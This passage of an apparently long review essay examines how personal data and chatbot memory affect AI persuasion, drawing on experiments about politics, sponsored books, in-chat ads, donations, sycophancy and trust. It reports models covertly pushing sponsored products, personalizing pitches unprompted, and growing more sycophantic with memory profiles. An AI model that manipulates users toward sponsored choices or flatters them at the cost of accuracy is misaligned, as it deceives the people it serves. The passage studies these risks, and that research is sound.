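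The strength of people's opinions clearly affects how much any model can persuade them. Lin and colleagues ran experiments on several votes, and in each one the models responded to what participants thought. In the contest between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, about whom most Americans had made up their minds, models arguing for opposite sides left people's preferences only 2.9 points apart. The gap was about ten points in Canada and Poland. It was 22.7 points among people without extreme views on a proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts, which many voters had probably thought little about. These differences between votes are far larger than any plausible effect of personal data.

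The evidence is less clear on whether strong opinions also reduce the tailoring gain. Salvi and colleagues divided their 30 topics into three groups by strength of opinion. On the topics that people felt most strongly about, GPT-4 with personal data was no longer significantly more persuasive than a human. The estimated odds were still 64.2% higher, but the confidence interval ran from 14.7% lower to 216.1% higher. Dividing the sample into three made the estimate too imprecise to show much either way. A good test would need thousands of people on each type of topic, with and without personal data.

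### What people reveal during the chat

If a profile adds little, one reason may be that people quickly reveal the relevant information in conversation. Someone who opposes a new housing development will probably mention the traffic, and any competent model will then address it, so a survey answer with the same complaint would be redundant.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared the persuasive effect of talking to a model with that of reading a 200-word message by the same model. With GPT-4o, the message had an effect of 6.1 points, and conversation was 2.94 points more persuasive. With GPT-4.5, the message had an effect of 6.9 points, and conversation was 3.60 points more persuasive. The researchers report these advantages as 41% and 52%, although 2.94 is 48% of 6.1.

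This advantage may not come from what people disclose in the chat, because a conversation differs from a short message in many other ways. It lasts longer, keeps people's attention, contains more information and lets the model answer objections. If each extra claim really added 0.30 points, ten to twelve more claims would produce the whole advantage without any tailoring. Disclosure could also be worth more than the advantage suggests, because some features of a conversation, such as being contradicted several times in a row, might reduce persuasion and hide part of the benefit.

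Two other results suggest that disclosure is only part of the explanation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human length and speed in their experiments with debaters, it became 4.2 points less persuasive, even though people had nearly as many chances to talk about themselves (6.4 turns per conversation compared with 6.5). The non-personalized model in Poland, which was instructed to ignore what people told it, kept most of the standard model's persuasive effect. That may be the best evidence so far on in-chat disclosure, although tailoring was not the only difference between the two models, because the non-personalized model's instructions also left out the advice to use analogies and answer counterarguments.

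Conversation seems to have less of an advantage over a message that is already tailored. In the experiment on conspiracy beliefs, a full conversation was only about 27% more persuasive than one message that responded to a person's written reasons. This fits the idea that conversation persuades partly by letting the chatbot learn someone's reasons. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the topics, models and messages all differed between experiments.

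A cleaner experiment would have one group talk with the model and another read a stranger's conversation on the same topic. Both groups would see equally long arguments with similar facts, but only the first would get answers to their own points. The second group also wouldn't take part in a conversation, so a third group could talk with a model that replies to the stranger's messages instead of theirs, as far as it can without seeming broken.

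All of these experiments asked people to discuss the subject on which the model was trying to change their minds, which is when a profile is most likely to repeat what the person is about to say anyway. By contrast, the accountant's request for a spreadsheet formula doesn't reveal that she fears failure, so a chatbot without memory could learn this only by asking. A stored profile could add more in that case than it did in any of these political conversations.

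## Experiments on purchases, donations and advice

Political opinions may be an unusually hard test for tailoring, because many people already hold firm ones and soon explain them to the chatbot. Someone choosing a novel often has no firm preference, so a single tailored remark might be enough to persuade them. Experiments on purchases and donations also measure what people do, rather than how they rate something from 0 to 100.

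So far, there is little evidence that tailoring works better for everyday decisions. Chatbots can strongly influence what people choose, but the largest effect came from chatbots without a profile of the user. The clearest gain from using personal information in a real choice was about a quarter of a cent.

### Choosing a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers randomly made a fifth of the books "sponsored", so people who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

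Some participants used an ordinary search page. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. One version of the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. Three others were instructed to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. Of these, one had no further conditions, one came with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and one was told to persuade covertly.

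| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

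Accuracy here measures what share of the books a person named as promoted were actually sponsored. People who noticed no bias, the large majority in most versions, scored zero.

Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made no clear difference. Instructing the chatbot to persuade people added 34 points, and the results were similar for all five models. The 5.7-point drop with labels was not statistically significant, and the people who saw labels took part two to three weeks after those who didn't.

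The researchers did not vary the personal information available to the chatbots. None had a profile of the user, and all could read what people said they liked to read. The increase from 26.8% to 61.2% is therefore the effect of telling a model to persuade, not a gain from tailoring.

The models did personalize without being told to. When they tried to persuade openly and without labels, they personalized their descriptions of sponsored books more often than those of other books, by 65 percentage points. Conversations with a larger gap were an estimated 11.8 points more likely to end with the choice of a sponsored book. Adding caveats about the other books (20.9 points) and describing them perfunctorily (18.9 points) were more strongly associated with sponsored choices. These are only correlations, because the models chose when to use each tactic. For example, a reader who talks freely about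 favourite novels may be easier both to personalize for and to please.

Participants could also swap their book for a $1 bonus. Depending on the version, 30% to 39% kept the book, but the differences were not significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created real conviction, since the people they had persuaded valued their books as much as everyone else did. But most people in every version took the dollar, although the average price in the catalogue was $7.40. The experiment measured choices that people didn't care much about, which are probably the easiest to influence.

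When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion versions, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The change after using the search page was 1.2 points and could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that an advertiser who matched products to users could achieve stronger effects. This is plausible, but they could not test it because they assigned sponsorship at random.

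### Advertisements written for a personality

Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, tested ads tailored to personality traits. They showed 400 Americans a one-line ad for a fictional phone, written by either GPT-3.5 or a human expert for people high in openness to experience or high in neuroticism. Participants rated the ad and then filled in a personality questionnaire.

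People high in openness reported a stronger intention to buy the phone in GPT-3.5's openness ad than everyone else did, averaging 4.14 out of 5 compared with 3.69. The ad written for neurotic people showed no such benefit. They averaged 3.77 and everyone else averaged 4.15, although this difference could be due to chance. A pitch that addresses the accountant's fear of failure might also bring no benefit if it mainly reminds her that she might fail.

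This comparison is between more open and less open people who read the same ad. The researchers could randomize which ad someone saw, but not how open that person was, and open people may be more interested in new phones whatever the ad says. Every ad was also written with a trait in mind, so the study can't show how much tailoring improves on a generic ad. When participants saw all four ads together, 58% chose one of the two openness ads, which may mean those ads were more attractive to most people.

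In a second experiment, 800 people compared AI-made ads with human-made ones that used general principles of persuasion, such as authority or scarcity. None of the ads used personal information, and 59.1% of people preferred the AI's version. The experiment tested only one pair of ads for each of four principles, and one of the researchers chose the AI ads from the output of three models, so the exact figure is weak evidence about AI advertising in general. But a good untargeted ad now costs almost nothing to write, so personalizing an ad is worthwhile only if it works better than an untargeted one.

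### Advertisements inside chatbot replies

An ad inside a chatbot's answer is harder to recognize than one beside it. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, the first version of *Ads that Talk Back*, built a chatbot to study this. It worked in four steps:

1. A model assigned the conversation to one of 576 topics, such as tourist destinations.
2. From the chat history, the model wrote a profile of the user's likely demographics, interests and personality.
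3. The system picked one of ten products for that topic at random, to imitate an advertising auction.
4. The chatbot worked the product into its answer, using the profile to personalize the mention.

The researchers asked 179 people to use the chatbot for tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. A third saw no ads, a third saw unlabelled ads, and a third saw ads with a small "Sponsored" link. The system produced its profiles after half an hour and a median of 20 messages.

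The chatbot mentioned advertised products about eight times per conversation. Most people noticed brand names, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. About a quarter of those who received ads asked follow-up questions about the products, such as whether TED-Ed was affordable. The GPT-4o chatbot with unlabelled ads received some of the highest ratings for credibility and helpfulness. Once participants knew that a chatbot might advertise to them this way, many called it manipulative and intrusive.

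No group saw untargeted ads, so the profiles may have contributed a lot to these reactions or nothing. Tang and colleagues also had only about 30 people for each combination of model and ad type, and nobody bought anything. The study is better evidence that people fail to recognize such ads than that the ads sell products.

### Donations and the cost of a wrong profile

Experiments on donations come closer to measuring how much tailoring adds to a message's effect on behaviour. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, gave Americans a ten-cent bonus, which they could keep or share among six cancer research charities. Each charity had a short social media post asking for money. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. In each set of three, one post was generic, one suited the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and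 one suited somebody else.

The falsely personalized posts were written for someone who differed from the reader in nearly every trait. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would see a post meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

In the first study, with 658 people, personalized posts raised no more than generic ones. Falsely personalized posts raised less, though the evidence for this difference was weaker in a second analysis that accounted for the fixed budget. In the second study, with 642 people, personalized posts received 13.7% of the bonus, generic posts 11.1% and falsely personalized posts 11.0%.

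The researchers think that personalization worked better in the second study because its human writers addressed people like themselves, whereas the writers in the first study, mostly graduate students, had to address many kinds of people. But the AI's posts were the same in both studies, and the researchers found no clear difference in how much personalization helped human and AI posts. A simpler explanation is that the true gain is small, and one study happened to detect it while the other didn't.

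A rise from 11.1% to 13.7% means 23% more money per post, but the difference is 0.26 cents. We also can't assume that a charity would raise 23% more by personalizing its appeals, because participants saw all six posts on one page and divided a fixed sum. A personalized post could therefore gain money that would otherwise have gone to another charity. Caffier and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which personalized chatbot conversations increased donations, but its comparison group talked about an unrelated subject, so it measured the effect of the whole conversation rather than personalization alone.

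In both studies, posts with the right profile did better than posts with the wrong one. Comparison with generic posts showed that in the first study this was mainly because the wrong profile made posts less effective, and in the second because the right profile made them more effective.

Ratings suggest that a wrong profile weakens a message more when an AI writes it than when a person does. On a seven-point scale of persuasiveness, the AI's posts in the second study averaged 4.94 when generic, 4.93 when correctly personalized and 4.55 when falsely personalized. Ratings of human posts barely changed. GPT-4.5 may have followed the profile more closely than the human writers did, which would have made the profile's errors more obvious.

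If wrong profiles make a chatbot less persuasive, the value of tailoring depends on how often profiles are right. In the invented city survey on driving charges, correct information added one point to the chatbot's effect, and another person's information took away three. On those numbers, tailoring would help on average only if more than 75% of profiles were correct, since at 75% the gains and losses cancel (0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3). With 90% correct, it would add an average of 0.6 points. Real profiles are more often partly wrong than completely wrong, so each mistake should usually do less harm. But one important outdated fact, such as the accountant's old fear of failure, could still make a profile worse than none.

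### Advice on an unfamiliar subject

*Personalized to Persuade* tested whether familiar comparisons help when people know nothing about a subject. In the experiment, 407 people in the UK read about a fictional city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. Then they talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

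The assistant used the same prepared arguments with everyone. For half of the participants, it said it would explain the arguments in terms of the person's job, studies or hobbies, and then used analogies from that field. Its tone was either neutral or warm, with praise and emojis.

The neutral assistant without personal references was the most persuasive. Adding only personal references or only warmth made it about seven points less effective at lowering people's confidence in the experts. Adding both made it 3.6 points less effective, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that personal references seemed natural from a warm assistant but jarring from a neutral one.

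This experiment doesn't show that personal information generally makes advice less persuasive. The assistant drew attention to its tailoring, which may have made people suspicious. The analogies also added about 21 words to each answer without adding any information about floods. When the researchers adjusted for the length and readability of the answers, neither personal references nor warmth had a significant effect on its own, though this adjustment may have removed part of the real effect because the personal references made the answers longer. Most importantly, the assistant had no information about what people had decided or why, so it couldn't address their reasons.

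The differences in confidence did not lead to similar differences in decisions. In every version, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget later rejected it. Everyone in the experiment talked to an assistant, so it isn't certain how many would have changed their minds without one. But only 9.5% of those who had first rejected the budget switched to approving it, which suggests people seldom changed their decisions at random. A plain assistant with no personal information seems to have been enough to turn many people against the experts' advice.

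### Genetically modified food

Many people in China distrust genetically modified crops. For *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had 813 people there discuss genetically modified food with a chatbot based on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. The chatbot received either no personal information, only the person's demographics, only their view of the risks, or both their demographics and their view.

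Across all four groups, attitudes improved from 3.77 to 4.62 on a seven-point scale. There was no group without a conversation, so some of this rise may have come from answering the same questions twice. Compared with the chatbot that had no personal information, the others had these additional effects:

| Information supplied | Tailoring gain | P value |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.060 points | 0.494 |
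| View of the risks | 0.107 points | 0.222 |
| Both | 0.193 points | 0.031 |

Demographics and beliefs may each have helped a little, since their separate gains add up to 0.167, close to the gain from supplying both. The results therefore don't really establish Xi and colleagues' claim that the two work only in combination because neither is specific enough alone. The combined result is also uncertain, because with three comparisons there is up to a 9% chance that at least one would look this strong by luck.

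On a 0–100 scale, 0.193 points would be about 3.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.3 to 6.2. This is several times the average gain of 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found for political issues, but the interval also includes 0.43. The design may also have understated the value of personal information. Everyone began by telling the chatbot their concerns about genetically modified food, so even the chatbot without a profile could respond to those concerns.

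### Weak opinions and real choices

These results give little support to the idea that tailoring helps more when people hold weak opinions. In the Chinese experiment, supplying both kinds of information added 0.263 points among people who were less worried about the risks and 0.157 points among the rest. Only the first figure was statistically significant, but the difference between them was well within the margin of error. In the flood experiment, nobody had an opinion about the city's budget beforehand, and the tailored framing did not help.

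Weak preferences probably make people easier to persuade in general, as the book experiment suggests. But if tailoring works mainly by answering people's own objections, it may make less difference to those who have never thought about the subject, because they have fewer objections to answer. A profile could still help the chatbot find something they care about, such as a reader's dislike of sad endings.

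The evidence on behaviour is also mixed. Some flood assistants changed people's confidence more than others, but there was no detectable difference in how many decisions they changed. In the second donation study, people didn't rate the AI's personalized posts as more persuasive than its generic ones, but personalized posts as a whole raised more money. Relying on ratings can therefore lead researchers to miss an effect on behaviour or to overestimate it.

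Researchers could easily adapt the book experiment into a better test by giving the persuading chatbot the participant's own reading history, a stranger's history or none, and making people pay for the book with money they could otherwise keep. The gain from tailoring would be the difference in sponsored purchases between the own-history and no-history groups. Repeating the test with a product people think harder about, such as insurance, would show whether the gain depends on how much they care about the purchase.

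### How companies use chats to select advertisements

Companies show so many advertisements that they have a reason to use personal information even if the gain from each one is small. Meta (2025) announced in October that more than a billion people used its AI assistant every month. It also said that from 16 December it would use people's interactions with its AI features to personalize the posts and ads they see on its platforms, including Facebook and Instagram.

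*Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* (Nusca, 2025) reports that users can adjust their ad preferences but can't opt out of this use of their chats, although Meta automatically excludes some conversations. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) explains that Facebook's privacy policy of 28 December 2025 covers a person's prompts, the AI's responses, and what other people tell the AI about that person. Someone could therefore add to a friend's profile by asking the AI for advice about that friend.

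OpenAI has changed its position on ads in ChatGPT. In November 2024, Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* reported that the company was not interested in them, while Microsoft already had ads in its Copilot chatbot and was planning a feature that would take a whole session into account. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a US trial on 9 February 2026, for adults on the free plan and the cheaper "Go" plan. By 11 August, the company had also launched ads in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

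OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* gives the rules as of October 2026. The system always uses the current conversation to choose ads. If a user has personalized ads turned on, it can also use past chats, memory and the ads that the person has clicked or hidden. Users can turn personalization off, or remove ads from the free plan by accepting fewer messages. Personalized ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a version that uses earlier activity only if users opt in.

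According to OpenAI, advertisers never see anyone's chats or memories, and ads don't appear near sensitive topics such as health or politics. OpenAI does not say on the same page whether something a person said about their health in one chat can influence an ad in a later chat about something else.

Google, by contrast, says Gemini chats "are not being used to show you ads", in a statement quoted in BGR's *Your Google Gemini Data Is Being Used For A Lot More*. Google's privacy page for Gemini, last updated on 26 October 2026, also covers this question. In the statement, Google describes its current practice but doesn't promise to keep it. Keeping chat data separate from advertising is one possible safeguard.

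In the book experiment, some chatbots argued for sponsored products, whereas OpenAI's ads appear below ChatGPT's answer with a label. The company states that the ads run on separate systems and do not influence what ChatGPT writes. According to OpenAI, advertisers supply a finished headline, description and image, and can add "context hints" about the conversations in which their product would be relevant. Memory can help choose which ad a person sees, but the ad doesn't contain an argument written for that person, so this is closer to traditional microtargeting. In the book experiment, putting sponsored products first had little effect unless the chatbot also argued for them, but those products were chosen at random, and an ad that matches what someone already wants might do much better.

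ChatGPT would give the accountant the same spreadsheet formula as before, but an ad below it would offer a course with a refund. ChatGPT's memory of her fear of failure could have helped determine which ad she saw. OpenAI could measure the effect of memory by ignoring it when selecting ads for a randomly chosen group of users, then comparing sales. In an update on 26 March 2026, OpenAI reported that people seldom dismissed ads, that trust had not fallen and that the ads were becoming more relevant. It gave no figures and did not compare personalized ads with ads chosen from the current chat alone.

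## What months of use add: agreement, trust and unrequested persuasion

Most of these experiments were over within an hour, but the accountant may talk to the same chatbot for years. In that time, it could gain influence over her even if its arguments never became better tailored to her. It could start to agree with her more, she could grow to trust it more, and its small, unrequested attempts to persuade her could add up. There is some evidence on each of these effects, but it comes from simulated users or from a few weeks of use at most.

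### Agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether people's real conversations increase it. Over two weeks, 38 American students asked a study chatbot an average of 90 everyday questions each. The researchers then had five models give advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the person had done anything wrong.

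The models answered with no history, with a student's full conversations, or with a memory profile that a model had distilled from them:

| Model | Sycophantic replies without history | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
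| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations behind it. But the profile came with an instruction to personalize, which may explain much of the difference. Filling the context window with unrelated artificial conversations also raised sycophancy, by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini, so some of the increase had nothing to do with the student.

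Political explanations gave a different result. Two of the models explained a possible government policy on each of ten topics, and students rated on a four-point scale how closely the explanations matched their own views. Adding a student's conversations made no significant difference on average, but the explanations moved a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views when the conversations gave the model a very accurate idea of the student's politics. Apparently, a model can flatter someone it knows little about but needs relevant information to adopt their point of view.

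In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) found a reason stored notes might be worse than full conversations. They generated short conversations in which a simulated user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked a model a related question. They gave the model either the whole conversation or a commercial memory system's notes on it, and counted how often the model abandoned a correct answer for the user's mistaken one.

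On moral dilemmas with a widely accepted answer, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7% of the time when given the whole conversation and between 18.1% and 41.2% of the time when given notes, depending on the memory system. On science and medical questions, the rate was 1.1% with the conversation and at most 3.7% with notes. The notes tended to keep the user's claim and omit the assistant's objections to it. With Mem0, the worst system, the rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake or challenged it, but it fell from 42.1% to 6.9% if the user had accepted the correction.

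This is close to a worst case, because the notes contained little except the mistaken belief and the question was about that belief. A real profile would also include many irrelevant facts. But the notes that Dash and colleagues found in ChatGPT, such as the one about a fear of failure, were also statements about the user that were too short to include the other side of the argument.

### Why agreement can entrench a view

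Persuasion experiments usually measure whether people's views change, but a chatbot's agreement may keep them from changing. Suppose the accountant is 70% sure that she would fail as a teacher. She mentions this several times over six months, and the chatbot, which has a note of it, agrees each time that staying in accounting is sensible. At the end she is still 70% sure. Comparing her ratings before and after would show no effect, even if she would have fallen to 50% with a chatbot that questioned her reasons. To detect the effect, researchers would need to compare her with similar people whose chatbots agreed with them less.

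Jain and Bensal measured what models wrote but not what users came to believe, so the idea that memory entrenches users' beliefs remains a hypothesis. Experiments on sycophancy without memory make it more plausible that agreement affects people. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which sycophantic advice about personal conflicts made people less willing to act for someone else's benefit.

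Agreement on one subject might also make a chatbot more persuasive on another. In the experiment by Eder and colleagues, people found a model more trustworthy when it shared their opinion. If that trust extends to other subjects, a chatbot that has agreed with the accountant about her career for months may more easily persuade her to take a spreadsheet course.

### Trust from a record of helpfulness

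A chatbot might also earn trust by being useful. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor.

In the third experiment, an AI assistant argued for the correct answer in all of the first four conversations with some people, and for the wrong answer in all four with others. In the fifth, it always argued against an answer that the participant had got right and felt very sure about. Half of the participants, chosen at random, learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how many of the 203 people who talked with the assistant gave up their correct answer in the end:

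| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

The record made a large difference with feedback, but without it the difference was not significant and ran in the opposite direction. The first two experiments, which ended with a question people were unsure about, gave a similar result. With feedback, the assistant persuaded 95% of people after a good record and 61% after a bad one. Without feedback, it persuaded about 90% after either record.

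These comparisons are between a good record and a terrible one. It is less clear whether months of good service make a chatbot more persuasive than a new one, because people trusted the assistant from the start. In the fourth experiment, the assistant won 83% of the first conversations in which it disagreed with someone and 90% of the final ones after a perfect record, an increase that was not statistically significant. This may understate the effect, because the assistant argued for the truth more often in the first conversations, and the truth is easier to argue for. A fairer comparison, which the researchers had not planned in advance, found a rise from 74% to 90%. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly lose trust in AI when they see it make mistakes, and gain little when they see it succeed.

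A single line stating the answer, with no conversation, also persuaded more people after a good record (25%) than after a bad one (6%). People may have learned that the source was reliable without feeling any closer to it. The assistant's manner may still matter, since across the four experiments it was more likely to succeed in conversations where it flattered the participant, though this may be partly because it praised people who were already starting to agree.

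The accountant can tell right away whether a spreadsheet formula works, but she may not find out for years whether career advice was good. If she trusts the chatbot's career advice because its formulas work, its record with formulas would give it influence in an area where she can't check it. Jones and colleagues did not test this, since all their questions had definite answers. The conversations also took place in a single session, and those in the first experiment lasted just over a minute on average.

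This kind of influence depends on what the user remembers about the chatbot, so erasing the chatbot's memory wouldn't remove it. A measurement of the tailoring gain would also leave it out, along with the effect of having confided in a machine.

### Persuasion that nobody requested

In most of the experiments on opinions and purchases, researchers told the model to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) studied what models do without that instruction. They turned 40 popular Reddit posts about marketing, mental health, politics and general knowledge into questions, and used them to start 6,000 simulated conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A model played the user in one of 15 styles, such as argumentative or emotional. Another model checked the replies against a list of 40 persuasive techniques.

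It found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of 372 highly rated human comments on the same Reddit posts. The most common techniques in the models' replies were logical appeals (68.9%) and framing (34.3%). The user's style made little difference, but the subject mattered. Encouragement, for example, appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% of all replies.

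The first figure is less alarming than it looks because the list of techniques includes logic, evidence and encouragement, so almost any helpful answer would count as persuasion. In one of the researchers' examples, a chatbot tells a depressed student that over 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode. This counts as "social proof", though it could also just be reassuring. Poungpeth and colleagues acknowledge that using a technique doesn't make a message persuasive, and they had no human participants, so they couldn't measure changes in opinion.

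When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, framing became 18.4 points more common than in ordinary replies, and invitations to reflect fell from about 21% of replies to 3.7%. Ordinary replies therefore leave people more room to think. The book experiment, in which the neutral chatbot had little effect on people's choices, also suggests that ordinary replies don't push people very far in any one direction.

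The audit did not test memory, which could change how such pushes accumulate. Without memory, a chatbot might frame a career question around salary one day and job satisfaction the next, and the two pushes would roughly cancel out. With a note about the user's money worries, it might frame the question around salary every time. The skewed career advice in Josh Joseph's example could arise this way without anyone intending it.

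### What the longer studies measured

No published randomized study appears to have measured how much more persuasive a chatbot is with each participant's own accumulated history than without it. Hölbling and colleagues found that most studies of persuasion by language models used simplified one-off situations, such as rating a single message.

In the closest study, by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had summaries of their earlier sessions, another's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third group's had no personal information.

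As the days passed, people felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent and useful, but memory made no significant difference to any of this. Memory also did not make people more willing to follow the chatbot's advice. After the first session, the memory group was less willing than the group without personalization. The chatbot had nothing to remember at that point, so the likely cause is its extra instructions on how to personalize.

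Two findings hint that memory matters. In a final task, the memory group accepted slightly more of the AI's plausible suggestions for new uses of a household object, though no more of its impossible ones. The number of personal details people disclosed also rose faster in the memory group, although they did not describe their conversations as more intimate. If that pattern holds over months, each stored detail could lead people to disclose more. Both findings come from exploratory analyses that did not correct for the number of tests, so they could easily be due to chance.

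*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a longer trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly varied whether the model had access to earlier chats and whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy. According to Akbulut and colleagues, memory did not make the model more appealing or affect people's social and emotional health, but it did make them more likely to see the model as a friend and as conscious. These findings do not show whether the model changed people's views on policy.

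### A design that would settle the question

Researchers could recruit regular chatbot users to do their everyday chatting with a study assistant for six months. They would save everyone's conversations but let only a random half of the assistants draw on them. At the start and end, participants would rate how much they agreed with a range of opinions and how sure they were of each answer. If memory entrenches views, people whose assistants had memory should change their minds less often than the other participants or become more certain.

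The second part would test persuasion. After the six months, the researchers would randomly assign people again, and the assistant would recommend a product or charity during an ordinary request for help:

| Group | What the assistant has besides the current chat |
|---|---|
| Own history | Memory from six months of the person's chats |
| Questionnaire | A few facts from a short survey |
| False history | Memory of an invented person |
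| No history | Nothing |
| New users | Nothing, and the person has never used this assistant |
| Control | Nothing, and the assistant makes no recommendation |

The tailoring gain would be the difference between the own-history and no-history groups. The questionnaire group would show whether months of memory add anything to a few basic facts. The false-history group would show how much harm a wrong profile does. Comparing the no-history group with new users would measure the effect of familiarity and trust. To make that comparison fair, the researchers would have to choose the new users at random from the original volunteers and make them wait. Every assistant would need the same model and instructions, to avoid the problem in the five-day study.

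The main outcome should be a choice that requires people to give something up, such as buying a course with money they could otherwise keep. Measuring opinions on a 0–100 scale, immediately and a month later, would allow comparison with the political experiments. The opening request should reveal nothing relevant to the recommendation, as with the spreadsheet formula.

Such a trial would need about 9,800 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gain, assuming a standard deviation of 25 points. If people's earlier and later ratings correlated at 0.8, about 3,500 per group would be enough. Few universities could afford a trial this large, but a company with millions of users could run one by switching memory off for some volunteers.

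Unlike the people in the hidden experiment on Reddit, participants would have to agree at the start that the assistant might sometimes try to influence them without telling them when. Over six months, they would probably stop watching for it. The assistant should make only true claims and recommend only things a sensible person might choose. It should not use what people had told it about their health, debts or distress, although the trial could then miss some of the strongest effects. An independent committee should be able to stop the trial if people seemed to be becoming dependent on the assistant. Afterwards, the researchers should explain which recommendations were part of the test, refund any purchases people regretted, and delete the conversations of anyone who asked.

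## Memory and retention designs, and what each one limits

No trial has tested accumulated memory, so nobody can say how much persuasion a limit on memory would prevent. Each limit acts on a particular step between a disclosure and its effect. In the accountant's case, a safeguard could keep her fear of failure out of the chat about retraining, stop the system from storing it, or keep it from shaping the reply about spreadsheets. Researchers have tested how well some designs work, usually by checking whether a model still has a fact or uses it where it doesn't belong.

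### Temporary chats

The simplest design stores nothing for later. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says that a temporary chat stays out of the user's history and creates no memories, but can use existing ones unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before sending the first message. A temporary chat would protect the accountant if she used it to talk about her career, but it would do less if she had already discussed her career in a regular chat and then asked about spreadsheets in a temporary one.

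If a user saves a temporary chat, it becomes a regular chat that memory can draw on. Even if they don't, OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

ChatGPT users can also lock a chat with a PIN, which hides it from their history and search. Tronco (2026) reports in *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* that this doesn't change how OpenAI stores the chat or uses it for training. According to OpenAI, new messages in a locked chat don't personalize regular chats, but anything ChatGPT remembered before the chat was locked stays in memory.

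If a chatbot has no memory, people have to explain their job, diet or project again in each chat. The chatbot can still tailor its replies to the current conversation, and in most of the experiments on political opinions, a model with only the conversation was nearly as persuasive as one with a profile.

### Asking before saving

A chatbot could show each note to the user and save it only if they approve. ChatGPT did not do this when Dash and colleagues audited it, and it stored nearly all of its notes without being asked to. Asking users to approve those notes would have meant about 30 questions for each person with stored memories. That seems bearable for people who had used ChatGPT for at least three months, although some would probably start approving notes without reading them. It would be harder to ask for approval of a summary that the system constantly rewrites.

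The accountant would at least see an inferred trait, such as "prefers low-risk options", before the system stored it. But she might well approve a note about her fear of failure, because it would improve the career advice she wants. Her approval wouldn't stop the chatbot from using the same note to sell her a course. And if the chatbot can search old conversations, rejecting a note makes little difference.

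### Leaving out sensitive subjects

By default, Claude does not store information about users' health, religion or politics, and OpenAI had a similar policy for ChatGPT. Such policies depend on how well software recognizes sensitive text, and the ChatGPT audit suggests that some is stored anyway.

The rule can also make a chatbot less useful. Loomba and Leong's *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (2026) describes a chatbot that uses a note about a gluten allergy when someone asks for dinner recommendations. A strict ban on health information would remove that note.

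A memory design that excludes only what EU law calls special categories of data would still leave much of what a persuader could use. A fear of failure, a tight budget and a wish to impress one's parents fall outside those categories, but a persuader could base a sales pitch on any of the three.

### Rewriting questions before sending them

Dash and colleagues built Attribution Shield, a tool that acts earlier, when the user is disclosing something. It predicts what a chatbot might store about the user from a message, then suggests a less revealing version. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

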